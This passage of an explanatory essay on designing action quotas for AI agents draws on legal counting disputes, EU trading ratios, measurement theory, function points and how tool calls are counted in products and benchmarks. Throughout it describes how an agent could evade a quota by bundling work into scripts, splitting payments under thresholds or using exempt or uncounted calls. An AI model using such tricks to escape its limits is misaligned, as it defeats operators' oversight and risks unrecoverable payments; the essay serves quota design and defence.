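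If the dealer had paid for each batch on a separate trip, the court would probably have counted six acts, although he would have bought the same cocaine from the same supplier. An overlap rule would be just as easy to exploit in a quota. An agent could reduce any number of refunds to one action by making each tool call finish one refund and start the next.

### One attack or two

Insurance policies often cap what the insurer pays for each "occurrence". In July 2001, companies controlled by the developer Larry Silverstein leased the World Trade Center and arranged about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. On 11 September, hijackers flew an airliner into each of the twin towers, about 17 minutes apart, and both towers collapsed. Silverstein sought about $7 billion on the grounds that there were two occurrences, but the insurers counted the coordinated attack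 as one and offered half as much.

Most of the insurers had not yet issued final policies, so the courts first had to establish what wording each had accepted. Silverstein's insurance broker had circulated a form that treated all losses from "one cause or … one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that the attack was plainly one occurrence for three insurers that had agreed to this form. Another insurer, Travelers, had used its own form, which did not define "occurrence". The court found the undefined term ambiguous and left a jury to decide how many occurrences there had been.

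In 2004, one jury decided that most of the insurers in its trial had accepted the broker's form and therefore owed for one occurrence. A second jury found two occurrences for nine insurers that had not accepted the form. The two crashes therefore counted as one event for some insurers and two for others, and the most that Silverstein could collect rose from about $3.5 billion to about $4.6 billion. The last insurers settled in 2007.

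Silverstein's own side had supplied the definition that cost him so much. A broad definition usually helps a policyholder with many small losses, because the deductible (the first part of a loss, which the insurer does not cover) applies once per occurrence, but it hurts one whose single loss exceeds the cap. Anyone choosing a unit should therefore test it on a very large case as well as everyday ones.

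### Orders from trading programs

European financial regulators have written a counting rule for software. A trading program can send, change and cancel huge numbers of orders while completing very few trades, and this can disrupt a market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017) therefore requires electronic trading venues to compare the orders that each member sends with the transactions that result. Venues calculate two ratios for every financial instrument, at least once per trading session:

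number ratio = (total number of orders ÷ total number of transactions) − 1

volume ratio = (total volume of orders ÷ total volume of transactions) − 1

A member breaks the limit if it exceeds the venue's maximum for either ratio. A transaction is a wholly or partly filled order. "Order" is broader than usual here and covers every message that submits, changes or cancels one. An annex lists how much each message counts.

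| What the member sends | Counts as |
|---|---|
| A new limit order, to buy or sell at a stated price or better | 1 |
| A cancellation of a limit order | 1 |
| A change to a limit order | 2 |
| A new quote, which offers both to buy and to sell | 2 |
| A change to a quote | 4 |
| A pegged order, whose price follows the best price on the market | 1 |

A change to a limit order counts as two orders because it amounts to cancelling the old order and entering a new one. A program therefore can't lower its count by combining the two steps in one message. A quote also counts as two orders because it combines an order to buy with an order to sell.

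Suppose a program enters ten limit orders for one company's shares, changes each four times, cancels eight and trades the other two in full. The new orders count as 10, the 40 changes as 80, at two each, and the cancellations as 8, for a total of 98. With two transactions, the number ratio is 98 ÷ 2 − 1 = 48. If the venue counted each message once, the total would be 58 and the ratio 28. If it counted only the ten original orders, the ratio would be 4. The same session could pass or fail a limit of 30, depending on how the venue counted a change.

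The second ratio, based on volume, detects large orders that go mostly untraded. If a program enters a single order for 10,000 shares and trades only 100 of them before the order lapses, the number ratio is 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 0, but the volume ratio is 10,000 ÷ 100 − 1 = 99. The number ratio detects many small orders that lapse. If a program trades one order for 10,000 shares in full and lets 1,000 orders for one share each lapse, the volume ratio is only 0.1, but the number ratio is 1,000. A shop could similarly cap both the number of refunds and the euros refunded.

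The annex leaves a gap for standing instructions. A pegged order counts once even though the venue may change its price any number of times, because the European Commission counts what members send and not the venue's later updates. A member that followed the market by changing an ordinary limit order would add two to its count with each change. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to limit the messages that members send to a venue. It would be a poor model for an agent that can set up recurring payments, because each setup would count once and then continue to move money.

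The formulas are also undefined for a member that sends thousands of orders and trades nothing, because they divide by zero. The regulation does not specify what a venue should do in that case, although such a member might be the kind the limit is meant to catch.

The legal database Better Regulation lists the European Commission's regulation as applicable, with no known changes. The UK has its own version, the FCA's *MiFID RTS 9*. *Directive (EU) 2024/790* amended the parent directive, so anyone who must comply with the ratio should check for later changes to it.

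### Who decides the doubtful cases

Almost all of these disputes were about what to count rather than what had happened. Both sides knew how many women Bell had driven across the state line and how many aircraft had hit the towers. But the Mann Act did not specify whether to count women or trips, and some insurers had agreed to pay per "occurrence" without defining the word, so each side appealed to the purpose of the rule. This settled the mail bag case, where the court was confident about what Congress wanted to protect, but it divided the justices in *Bell*.

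A rule can also settle in advance how to treat a case that its wording does not cover. American criminal law defaults to the lower count. The European Commission tells venues to treat an unlisted order type like the most similar one in the annex. The World Trade Center insurance policies without a definition had no such default, and the policyholder and insurers spent years in court before a jury decided the count.

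American courts default to the lower count because a higher one may keep a person in prison for longer. That default would be a bad one for an AI agent's quota. An agent that reaches its quota has to stop and ask for approval, which usually takes someone a few minutes, whereas counting too low could let the agent pay out money that the shop can't recover. If the shop's rule leaves it unclear whether the refund script used 1 action or 40, the software should therefore count 40 until a person decides otherwise.

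## What makes a unit fit for a budget

A quota works only if it makes sense to add the numbers it counts, and for many numbers it doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Measurement theory studies which arithmetic makes sense for which numbers, so it can rule out some units before anyone writes a quota.

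### Which numbers can be added

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it was possible to measure sensations such as loudness. Seven years later its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The committee had used a loudness scale by the psychologist S. S. Stevens as its test case. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that measurement is any assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules, and that different rules produce different types of scale. The type depends on how far the numbers can be changed without losing information.

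| Scale | What the numbers convey | Changes that lose nothing | Example from a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any relabelling that keeps different things apart | 1 = read, 2 = write, 3 = delete |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Risk levels 1, 2 and 3 |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | The time of day of a refund |
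| Ratio | All of these, and equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Euros refunded |
| Absolute | How many things there are | None | Refund requests received |

Stevens originally listed four types of scale and treated counting as a ratio scale. He later called ratio scales with a natural unit "absolute". Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, give the example of California having a larger population than New York. We can express an age in years or months, but a count of people or refunds has no other unit to convert to.

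Risk levels that only rank actions can't be meaningfully added up for a budget. Suppose an operator scores low-risk actions 1, medium-risk actions 2 and high-risk actions 3. A day with seven low-risk actions totals 7, and a day with two high-risk actions totals 6. Scores of 1, 5 and 20 would keep the levels in the same order, but the totals would be 7 and 40. An operator who knows only the order can't tell which day used more of the budget. The irreversibility scores in *The Controllability Trap* have the same problem. Adding them makes sense only if two actions that score 0.5 are together as serious as one that scores 1.

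Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rules about which calculations suit which scale. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use his terms today ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, though his rules forbid it. An analyst exploring data can average ordinal scores and check the conclusion another way. But a quota stops the agent at a particular total, so an arbitrary choice of scores determines what the agent may do.

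### Joining two actions

The standard account of when numbers add up is the theory of extensive measurement, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). It starts with things that we can compare and join, such as rods laid end to end or weights in one pan of a balance. Write a ∘ b for a and b joined, and a ≿ b for "a is at least as great as b". A measure f then has to satisfy two conditions:

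f(a) ≥ f(b) if and only if a ≿ b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

Such a measure exists only if the things being measured meet certain requirements, which Luce and Suppes list. Payments in euros meet all of them, but the harm an agent does can violate at least four.

- *Order must not matter.* Backing up a database and then deleting it is a nuisance. Deleting it first leaves nothing to back up.
- *Doing something twice must amount to more than doing it once.* Deleting the same file a second time changes nothing.
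- *Joining the same thing to both sides must not reverse a comparison.* While a backup exists, deleting a file may be less serious than sending a customer the wrong email. If the agent also deletes the backup in both cases, deleting the file becomes the more serious of the two.
- *Enough copies of the smaller thing must equal the larger.* An operator may believe that no number of routine database lookups is as bad as one leaked password. That operator can't put both on a single scale and needs a separate cap for each.

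Whether a quantity adds up also depends on how the things being measured are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes electrical resistance as additive for resistors connected in series, so two 100-ohm resistors make 200 ohms. In parallel, they make 50. Similarly, two agents that each add ten items to a stock record will raise it by 20 if they take turns, but may raise it by only 10 if they work at the same time and one overwrites the other's update.

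A budget is a running sum, so a quantity that doesn't add up can't be budgeted that way, though it can still serve as a limit on each action separately. For measurement in general, Stevens was probably right that theorists made too much of physical addition. He pointed out that someone with three suitable balances could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two in one pan. Scientists also measure temperature without adding temperatures.

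### Four tests of a unit

A unit can add up correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is something people want to know about but cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct. Since nobody can compare the scores with the construct directly, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that researchers should derive predictions from their theory of the construct and check whether the scores match them. If a quota is meant to limit harm, days with higher counts should have more complaints, more reversed transactions and more hours of repair. The count should not depend on irrelevant things, such as whether the agent uses scripts or separate calls.

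Together with the arithmetic, this gives four tests for a unit:

1. **Agreement.** Two people or programs that apply the counting rule to the same record get the same count.
2. **Repackaging.** The count stays the same when the agent does the same work in larger or smaller steps.
3. **Addition.** The count for two pieces of work done together equals the sum of their separate counts.
4. **Validity.** The count rises and falls with whatever the operator set the quota to limit.

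Tool calls can easily pass the first test but fail the second, as in the refund job, where one script replaced 80 calls. A count of customers affected passes the second test but fails the third. If an agent refunds 40 customers in the morning and emails the same 40 in the afternoon, each job affects 40 customers, but the total for both jobs is also 40, not 80.

Two counters are harder to bring into agreement when they use different instruments. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means only the operations used to measure it, so length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a pulse of light are strictly two concepts. He allowed scientists to use one name for both while the results agree within experimental error. Few philosophers now accept his theory of meaning, but his caution is good advice for an operator who counts "refunds" from the agent's log one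 day and from the payment service's records another. A request that timed out and succeeded on the second attempt might appear as two refunds in the log and one in the payment service's records.

### Why the charge must be proportional

The tests on repackaging and addition almost completely determine how many units a counting rule may assign to an action. Let x be the content of an action, measured in whatever the operator wants to limit, such as euros refunded, and let f(x) be the number of units the rule assigns to it. Two pieces of work with contents x and y use f(x) + f(y) units if the agent does them separately and f(x + y) units if it does them as one action.

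- If f(x + y) < f(x) + f(y), the agent saves units by bundling.
- If f(x + y) > f(x) + f(y), the agent saves units by splitting.

The agent gains from neither splitting nor combining actions only if the charge f is additive, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. Four steps show that very few charges are additive.

1. Setting y equal to x gives f(2x) = 2f(x). Adding another x each time gives f(nx) = n·f(x) for any whole number n.
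2. Write k for f(1), the charge for one euro. By step 1, a refund of n euros costs kn.
3. Divide m euros into n equal parts. Each part is m/n euros, and the n parts together must cost km, so f(m/n) = k·m/n. The charge is therefore proportional for every fraction.
4. Some quantities, such as time, can also take values that are not fractions. Suppose the charge never falls as content grows. For any x, choose fractions p and q with p < x < q. Then kp ≤ f(x) ≤ kq. Since p and q can be as close to x as we like, f(x) = kx.

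A quota in euros needs only the first three steps, because money comes in whole cents. The assumption in step 4 holds in practice, because an additive charge that is never negative can't fall: f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), which is at least f(x). The mathematician Georg Hamel proved in 1905 that without any such assumption the equation has other solutions, but they are so irregular that nobody can write one down.

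k can be any convenient size, since doubling both k and the cap changes nothing. The table compares some possible charges for a payment of x euros, including the proportional one.

| Charge for a payment of x euros | One payment of 200 | Four payments of 50 | What saves units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | Bundling |
| 1 + x/100 | 3 | 6 | Bundling |
| x/100, rounded up | 2 | 4 | Bundling |
| 0 up to 100 euros, x/100 above that | 2 | 0 | Splitting |
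| (x/100)² | 4 | 1 | Splitting |
| x/100 | 2 | 2 | Neither |

The charge in the top row is one unit per call, whatever the call contains, so an agent can always use fewer units by putting more into each call. A fixed charge added to a proportional one has the same fault in a milder form. A threshold below which actions use no units rewards splitting instead, because an agent can divide any large payment into payments below the threshold. Some rules reward both combining and splitting. If each payment above 100 euros uses one unit and smaller payments use none, paying 300 euros uses 2 units as two payments of 150, 1 unit as a single payment, and none as six payments of 50.

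Rounding is easy to overlook. An operator who rounds each charge up to a whole unit rewards bundling, and one who rounds each charge down rewards splitting. Keeping the fractions and rounding only the day's total avoids both. (All of this assumes that the charge depends on the action alone. A charge that also depends on the day's running total can close the gap below a threshold.)

An operator may have good reasons to depart from proportionality. If every call to an outside service costs 10 cents whatever it contains, an agent saves money by bundling its calls, and a quota meant to control cost should include the fixed fee. The operator may also fear one mistaken payment of 20,000 euros more than 400 mistaken payments of 50 euros, because someone might notice the small ones in time to stop the rest. The operator could then make the charge rise faster than the amount, but that would also reward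 an agent for sending the 20,000 euros as 400 payments within a second, when nobody could intervene. A proportional charge with a separate ceiling on each payment is simpler, though an agent can still get round the ceiling by splitting a payment.

### The same rule for creditors and miners

Economists have found proportional rules in related problems, where people share a fixed sum and can pretend to be more or fewer people than they are. One such problem is dividing a bankrupt firm's assets. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) recounts Barry O'Neill's 1982 proof that paying creditors in proportion to their claims is the only rule under which merging or splitting claims never changes the total award, given some further conditions such as equal treatment of equal claims.

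Suppose a firm has 90 euros left and owes 100 to Anna and 50 to Ben. One traditional rule gives creditors equal amounts, up to the size of their claims, so each gets 45. If Anna splits her claim equally between two companies, there are three claims of 50, each of which gets 30, and she collects 60. Another rule makes creditors bear equal losses, so Anna gets 70 and Ben 20. Splitting would then reduce Anna's share to 60, because three equal claims would still get 30 each, and the owners of two of those claims would gain by merging them. The proportional rule gives Anna 60 and Ben 30 however they split or merge their claims.

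Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a similar result for Bitcoin, which rewards "miners" for computing work. They considered rules that pay out the whole reward, never pay a negative amount and don't depend on who the miners are. Among these, only a rule that rewards miners in proportion to their computing power gives them no reason to open extra accounts or pool their machines, provided that they care only about their average reward. Miners would gain by pooling if rewards were proportional to the square of each miner's computing power, and by opening more accounts if rewards were proportional to its square root. For a quota these incentives are reversed, because an agent wants its charge to be low.

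A charge that is proportional only on average can still give an agent a reason to combine or split its actions. Bitcoin uses a kind of lottery in which one miner takes each reward, and Chen and colleagues proved that if miners dislike risk, no such rule that pays anything can discourage both pooling and extra accounts. Giving each miner a fixed proportional share solves the problem. An operator could create a similar problem by reviewing one refund in ten at random and charging ten units for each one reviewed. The average charge would be proportional, but an agent close to its cap could still have reason to prefer one large gamble or many small ones. A definite charge for every refund is safer.

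Even with a neutral charge, the approval queue can still reward an agent for splitting or merging its requests, since requests made after it reaches its quota may have to wait for a person's approval. *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) shows that splitting a job can shorten the wait if the shortest jobs go first, and merging jobs can do so if the longest go first. No fixed order removes both incentives, though a suitable random one does if users care only about their expected wait. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that, when the shortest jobs go first and the server can see a job's length but not its owner, no system of payments prevents both merging and splitting.

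### What to use for x

The derivation determines the form of the charge, but the operator still has to decide what x measures. If x is the number of refunds, a charge of one unit per refund is proportional, and the 40-refund script uses 40 units. But an agent that pays one customer 200 euros in four parts has made four refunds, so its count depends on how it divided the payment. Measuring x in euros avoids this problem. For emails, the operator has to choose between counting messages and counting recipients, because one message can go to 40 people.

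When several things matter, each can have its own rate. An operator could count one unit per 100 euros refunded and a tenth of a unit per email recipient, and the total would still favor neither large nor small actions. Setting the rates raises the same difficulty as setting the weights in Bhati's formula.

Probabilities of breakage add up only for events that can't happen together, which is why the 40 independent changes in the earlier example had a joint risk of 33 per cent and not 40. Risks of independent changes do add up exactly on a logarithmic scale. If p is the chance that a change breaks something, its value on this scale is x = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A change with a 1 per cent risk has an x of about 0.01005, so a cap of 0.105 allows ten of them, with a joint risk of 9.6 per cent. If the changes are not independent, perhaps because one faulty script made them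 all, the sum can be far from the true risk.

### Software size as a precedent

Since the 1970s, software engineers have tried to define a unit of work that different people count the same way and that doesn't depend on how a programmer wrote the program. *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability* (Connolley, 1990), an MIT thesis, describes two problems with the older unit, the line of code. People disagreed about whether to include comments, for example, and one author listed eleven ways of counting lines. The same program could also be far longer in one programming language than in another.

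Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed function points in 1979 to measure what a program does for its users. A counter lists five kinds of component: the inputs, outputs and inquiries that a user can make, the groups of data that the program maintains, and those that it borrows from other programs. The counter rates each as low, average or high in complexity, looks up its points in a table and adds them. A printed report with five data fields from two files is an average output, worth 5 points. In the original method the counter then scores 14 general characteristics of the program, such as ease of installation, from 0 to 5, and calculates

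adjusted points = unadjusted points × (0.65 + 0.01 × sum of the 14 scores).

The International Function Point Users Group (IFPUG), which maintains the method, uses the elementary process to decide where one input or output stops and the next begins. An elementary process is the smallest activity that means something to the user, is complete in itself and leaves the business in a consistent state. Adding an employee to a payroll system is one elementary process, and typing in the employee's address is only part of it. A shop could use this rule to count a refund request and the resulting accounting entry as one refund. The rule doesn't prevent an agent from splitting a 200-euro refund into four refunds of 50 euros, because each is also a complete transaction.

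Wittig, Finnie and Morris (1998) acknowledge in *Function Points AHP Verification* that function points violate theoretical frameworks for measurement. One difficulty is that "low", "average" and "high" form an ordinal scale, but the method turns them into points and adds them. The table's top row also caps each output at 7 points, so combining two average outputs into one reduces their total from 10 points to at most 7.

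A newer method, from the organisation COSMIC (2020), counts four kinds of data movement. An Entry brings a group of data in from a user, an Exit sends one out, a Read fetches one from storage and a Write stores one. Each movement counts as one COSMIC function point, and a program's size is the total. A refund function that receives a request, reads the order, stores the refund and sends a confirmation has a size of 4. There is no upper limit, so every movement in a large function still adds a full point. However, each separate function needs its own Entry and at least one Exit or Write. If the requirements called for one function to look up the order and another to refund it, the total would be about 6 instead of 4.

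Neither method provides a unit that a quota can use unchanged. COSMIC bases size on the types of data movement, not on how often they occur, so the refund function has a size of 4 whether it runs once or 40,000 times. That is sensible for pricing the work of building a program, but it would not limit how often an agent runs one. The international standard for the method (ISO/IEC, 2011) also excludes software dominated by complex algorithms, including self-learning software. The experience of writing counting rules and checking whether people can follow them does carry over to quotas.

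### How closely trained counters agree

Connolley ran one of the more careful checks of whether different people get the same function point count for the same program. Chris Kemerer, who published his own field experiment on the subject in 1993, supervised the work. Twenty-five organisations each chose one or two of their real programs and had people count the function points independently, using the same manual. The programs averaged 582 points, and a count took 4.6 hours on average. For the 29 programs that two people counted under the standard rules, the correlation between the counts was 0.93, and each count differed from the average of its pair by 10.5 per cent on average. For a program of average size, that means counts of about 521 and 643.

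The gap between the two counters is therefore about 21 per cent of their average. *Theoretical Count of Function Points for Non-Measurable Items* (2011) describes a Brazilian contract in which a point costs 480 reais. At that price, a gap of 122 points would be worth more than 58,000 reais. With a quota of 20 actions, a gap of the same proportion would mean that one counter reports 18 actions and the other 22.

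Counters agreed less in earlier work. In 1990, Graham Low and Ross Jeffery had 22 experienced counters measure two small programs, and the standard deviations were 45.5 and 33.8 per cent of the average counts. Connolley converts these to 23 to 31 per cent on the thesis's own measure. A conversion that allows for Connolley's use of pairs gives roughly 19 to 26 per cent, still about twice the thesis's result. Low and Jeffery apparently did not give their counters a common manual, which Connolley considers the most likely explanation for the difference. Connolley's pairs also worked for the same organisation and may have shared habits that the manual didn't cover, so counters from different organisations might agree less.

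People agreed more closely on totals than on the categories within them. Counts of borrowed data differed from the pair's average by 47.5 per cent and counts of inquiries by 35 per cent, but the unadjusted totals differed by only 10.3 per cent. Connolley attributes this to people often agreeing that something counted but disagreeing about its category, which shifted counts between categories without changing the total. An operator who sets separate caps for "updates" and "corrections" should therefore expect more disputes than one who sets a single cap on both. Neither experience nor program size made a clear difference to agreement, although there were too few pairs in each group to be sure.

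Kemerer and Porter (1992), in *Improving the reliability of function point measurement*, later surveyed current practice to identify the main sources of variation. Ungan, Demirors and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study on the Reliability of COSMIC Measurement Results*, used an experiment to find out why individuals' counts differ under COSMIC. Simpler units did not eliminate the variation. Software that counts refund requests in a payment service's records avoids much of it by applying the same instructions every time, but people can still disagree about whether those instructions were the right ones.

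Agreement is little evidence of validity. Function points are supposed to predict how much work a program will take, and Connolley reviews several attempts to check this. In Albrecht's own data on 24 IBM programs, size and hours of work had a correlation of at least 0.86. When Kemerer tried four estimation models on 15 other projects in 1987, the one based on function points was wrong by 103 per cent on average. SLIM, a model based on lines of code, was wrong by 772 per cent, yet its estimates followed the real differences between projects more closely than the other three models' did. A company could therefore correct much of SLIM's error by using its own records to adjust k, but adjusting k would not fix a unit that ranked the projects wrongly.

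A unit can also stop being valid when an agent takes over work that people used to do. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software that AI agents build, describes function points as a measure of the complexity "that human developers must implement". A payroll system has the same number of function points whether a human team or an agent writes it, but a company that multiplied those points by its old rate of hours per point would badly misjudge the cost of the agent's work.

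## Counting tool calls and model responses

Tool calls and model responses are the obvious units to try first, because an agent's log already lists both. But two people reading the same log can get different totals unless they agree on where to count, which calls are exempt, how to treat failures, and how to count several commands sent as one. Companies and researchers have answered each of these questions in conflicting ways.

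### Where the counter sits

Suppose the shop's support agent makes three tool calls. One is malformed, so the software around the model can't run it. Another would delete a customer's account, which the agent has no permission to do. The last runs the script that sends 40 refunds and 40 emails. A counter that reads the model's output records three calls, and a counter placed after the software's format and permission checks records one. The payment and mail services together record 80 actions.

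An operator who wants to know what the agent tried to do needs the count from the model's output, which includes the attempt to delete the account. The software is the easiest place to stop a call before it runs. Only the services can reliably count the calls a script sends, but each records only the calls it receives and may not separate the agent's calls from anyone else's.

Celigo, which sells software for connecting business applications, counts tool calls at the server that receives them. Its customers can set up servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Every request to use a tool on one of these servers counts as one MCP call, whoever makes it, and Celigo pools the calls from all of a customer's servers. If one of Celigo's own agents makes the request, the server records an MCP call and the agent separately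 records an action, so adding the two totals together would count the same request twice.

A usage count works as a quota only if something stops the agent at the limit. Celigo emails customers when they approach or exceed their allowance, but does not block further calls. Miro, an online whiteboard company, by contrast sets daily limits. According to its *MCP Usage and Daily Limits*, a free plan includes 100 tool calls a day and an Enterprise plan 10,000. The count resets at midnight UTC, which is 1 a.m. in Berlin in winter and 2 a.m. in summer.

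### Which calls are free

*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually detailed counting rule. It tests how well AI models divide a limited budget among six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. In one version of the test, the agent types commands into a shell, a program that runs them. One quota covers all six problems, and the agent can see how much is left. The software classifies each command before running it.

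| Command | Units |
|---|---|
| Compile, run or test a program | 1 |
| Search, sort or otherwise process text | 1 |
| Do arithmetic in the shell | 1 |
| Read, copy or edit a file | 0 |
| Record a final answer or end the session | 0 |
| Note which problem the agent is working on | 0 |
| Combine a free operation with a counted one | 1 |
| Attempt a counted operation with no quota left | 0, and the software blocks it |

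This rule suits a test of how agents use computing effort. It would suit the shop badly, because the shop's concern is changes to its records, and the rule counts searching a file as one action but doesn't count editing one. The rule also doesn't count the model's own reasoning. With a quota of one counted action, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 4.46 of the six mathematics problems, because it could work out answers in its messages without using up the quota.

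The rule that final answers don't count toward the quota is worth copying. An agent that has used up its quota can still hand in the solutions it has, but it can't run anything more to improve them. A shop could likewise let an agent that has reached its cap report what it has done and pass the customer to a human.

Requests for permission should not count toward the quota either. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One, OpenAI's Codex CLI, has a tool the model uses to ask for more access to the computer. Another, OpenHands, has a tool that only records the model's reasoning. If every tool call used one unit of the quota, an agent near its cap would have a reason to stop asking for permission and stop recording its reasoning.

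Under Wang and colleagues' rule, a malformed tool call goes into the log as an error but doesn't count toward the quota, so an agent that produced only malformed calls would never reach its cap. An operator who exempts some calls from the quota should therefore also cap model responses.

### Failures and retries

Suppose the support agent looks up a customer and sends a refund request, which times out. It retries the request successfully, then emails the customer. Celigo would count four calls, because it counts both failed calls and retries.

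Zapier, which also connects business applications, would count three calls. It charges only for successful calls, at a fixed rate of two "tasks" each, so this job would normally use six. According to an earlier Zapier page, some operations are always free, including listing the available tools and viewing past actions.

Zapier's current pricing shows why an operator shouldn't use a billing unit for a quota. Zapier has suspended the charge for successful calls through its MCP server from 23 November 2026 to 5 January 2027. Until the charge resumes, an agent with a quota of 40 Zapier tasks a day could make any number of these calls without using any of its quota.

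"Success" also needs a definition. Workato, another company in the same business, explains its rules in *Understand usage*. Failed operations are free, but an operation that returns an expected error and otherwise finishes as intended counts as successful. Looking up a customer who doesn't exist could therefore use a unit. Workato's *Understanding usage* adds that one complete run of a "recipe", a stored sequence of steps, counts as one MCP call if it finishes without an internal error. By that wording, a recipe that paid 39 customers and crashed on the fortieth wouldn't count as an MCP call, although Workato's general rules do count steps that finished before a crash.

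Counting only successful calls is risky for a quota meant to limit harm, although charging only for success makes sense for a company that sells results. If a refund call times out, the agent got no answer in time, but the payment service may have sent the money anyway. A retry would then pay the customer twice, and a rule that ignores failures would count only one refund.

Wang and colleagues count a command against the quota as soon as the software accepts it, even if it then fails or times out. Commands that the software blocks don't count, because they never ran. This is a sensible default for payments too. But an agent can use up its whole quota on a service that is down for the afternoon, so the shop might restore the unit once the payment service confirms that no money moved.

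### Chained shell commands

Many agents do most of their work through a shell, which lets them join several commands in one line. For example, an agent might send

`ls orders && grep late orders/list.csv && python refund.py`

to list the files in a folder, search one of them for late orders and run a refund program. The symbol `&&` tells the shell to run the next command only if the previous one succeeded.

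Wang and colleagues would count this line as one unit, since a command uses one unit however many counted operations it contains. If the agent sent the same three commands separately, they would use two units, one for the search, one for the program and none for the listing. Their software limits this kind of combining by blocking any counted command that touches the files of more than one problem, so an agent can't work through all six problems' files in a single command.

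*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) counts each part of such a line separately. The researchers had agents reproduce the results of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods. Some agents had separate tools for reading and writing files, while others did nearly everything through a shell, so a plain count of tool calls would have been unfair. The researchers split each shell command at boundaries such as `&&` and classified each part by its first word. The line above would count as one navigation, one search and one execution, whether the agent sent the parts together or separately. A counter that kept only the last part would record the execution and miss the search.

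Splitting makes the count less dependent on how the agent packages its commands, but it has three weaknesses as a rule for a quota.

- It counts commands that never ran. `grep` reports failure when it finds no match, so in that case the refund program would not start, but the text of the line still has three parts.
- It misses repetition. A shell loop that runs the refund program 40 times contains the program's name once.
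- It needs a full list of boundaries. Kohler and colleagues' description gives `&&` as an example without listing the others, so two people could disagree about a pipe, the symbol that feeds one command's output into the next.

They also do not split a "heredoc", a block of text inside a command that an agent can use to send an entire program to be run. A 200-line program sent this way counts as one action.

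The researchers also measured the same work by the number of characters the model wrote in its tool calls. GPT-5.4 running in an agent called OpenCode made more than twice as many calls as any other combination of model and agent, and a large share of them were for reading files. When measured by characters, reading almost disappeared, and most of the text went into writing files. A command to read a file may be a dozen characters long, however important the file is. The number of characters in each category also depends on how a model runs its programs. GPT-5.4 mostly sent them inside commands, while the model GLM-5 saved them as files first, which moved its characters from "execution" to "writing".

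### Large tools and small tools

The number of calls also depends on how much work each tool does. Rombaut found that the 13 coding agents gave their models between 0 and 37 tools. The agents that let the model direct the work all provided tools for reading, searching, editing and running code. An agent called mini-swe-agent does all four through a single shell tool. Moatless Tools has six search tools, including separate ones for finding a class, a function and a snippet of code.

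A mini-swe-agent model could therefore do in one line what takes a Moatless model several calls. If an operator replaced one agent with the other and kept the quota at 20 tool calls, the amount of work the quota allowed would change.

A count of tool calls can miss file changes altogether. In Aider, the agent with no tools, the user chooses which files to work on, and the model writes its edits as ordinary text, which the software then finds and applies. A session can therefore rewrite a file without any tool calls. A count can also include calls that haven't yet changed a file. In one version of Agentless, the model calls an editing tool that always returns a success message, but the software collects these calls and applies the edits later.

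Counting model responses avoids some of these differences but adds others. AutoCodeRover uses one model response to describe a search in plain language and another to turn that description into a tool call. Over a maximum of 15 search rounds, the second step can add 15 responses, not counting retries, that an agent with a different design would not need.

Developers also have reasons to make steps larger. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYACT*, designed a system in which an agent can choose among mouse clicks, shell commands and high-level tools that complete a whole operation. They state its goal as maximising

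P(success | I) − λ|τ|,

where I is the task, |τ| is the number of steps and λ sets the penalty for each step. A tool that replaces ten clicks saves nine steps. On a test built from 198 tasks in seven desktop applications, their system succeeded 77.27 per cent of the time with 50 steps, about half as many as most competing systems needed. Such an agent would use less of a quota on steps without necessarily changing less on the computer.

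### Two agents on the same 50 tasks

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, show how much the choice of unit matters. They tested agents that operate a desktop computer using screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard, and counted individual actions, batches and model responses. An individual action is one click, one typed string, one key combination or one requested wait. A batch is a request containing one or more actions, which the computer carries out in order. Model responses count even if they contain no action. If an agent clicks a field, types a name and presses Enter, it takes three individual actions, but these make up one batch if sent in one request and three batches if sent in three.

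The table gives averages per task for four agents on the same 50 tasks. The score allows partial credit.

| Model and reasoning effort | Batches | Individual actions | Model responses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, high | 8.92 | 113.60 | 10.70 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 16.60 | 20.02 | 18.52 | 91.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1, very high | 69.82 | 145.56 | 26.02 | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 39.52 | 40.26 | 56.02 | 33.6% |

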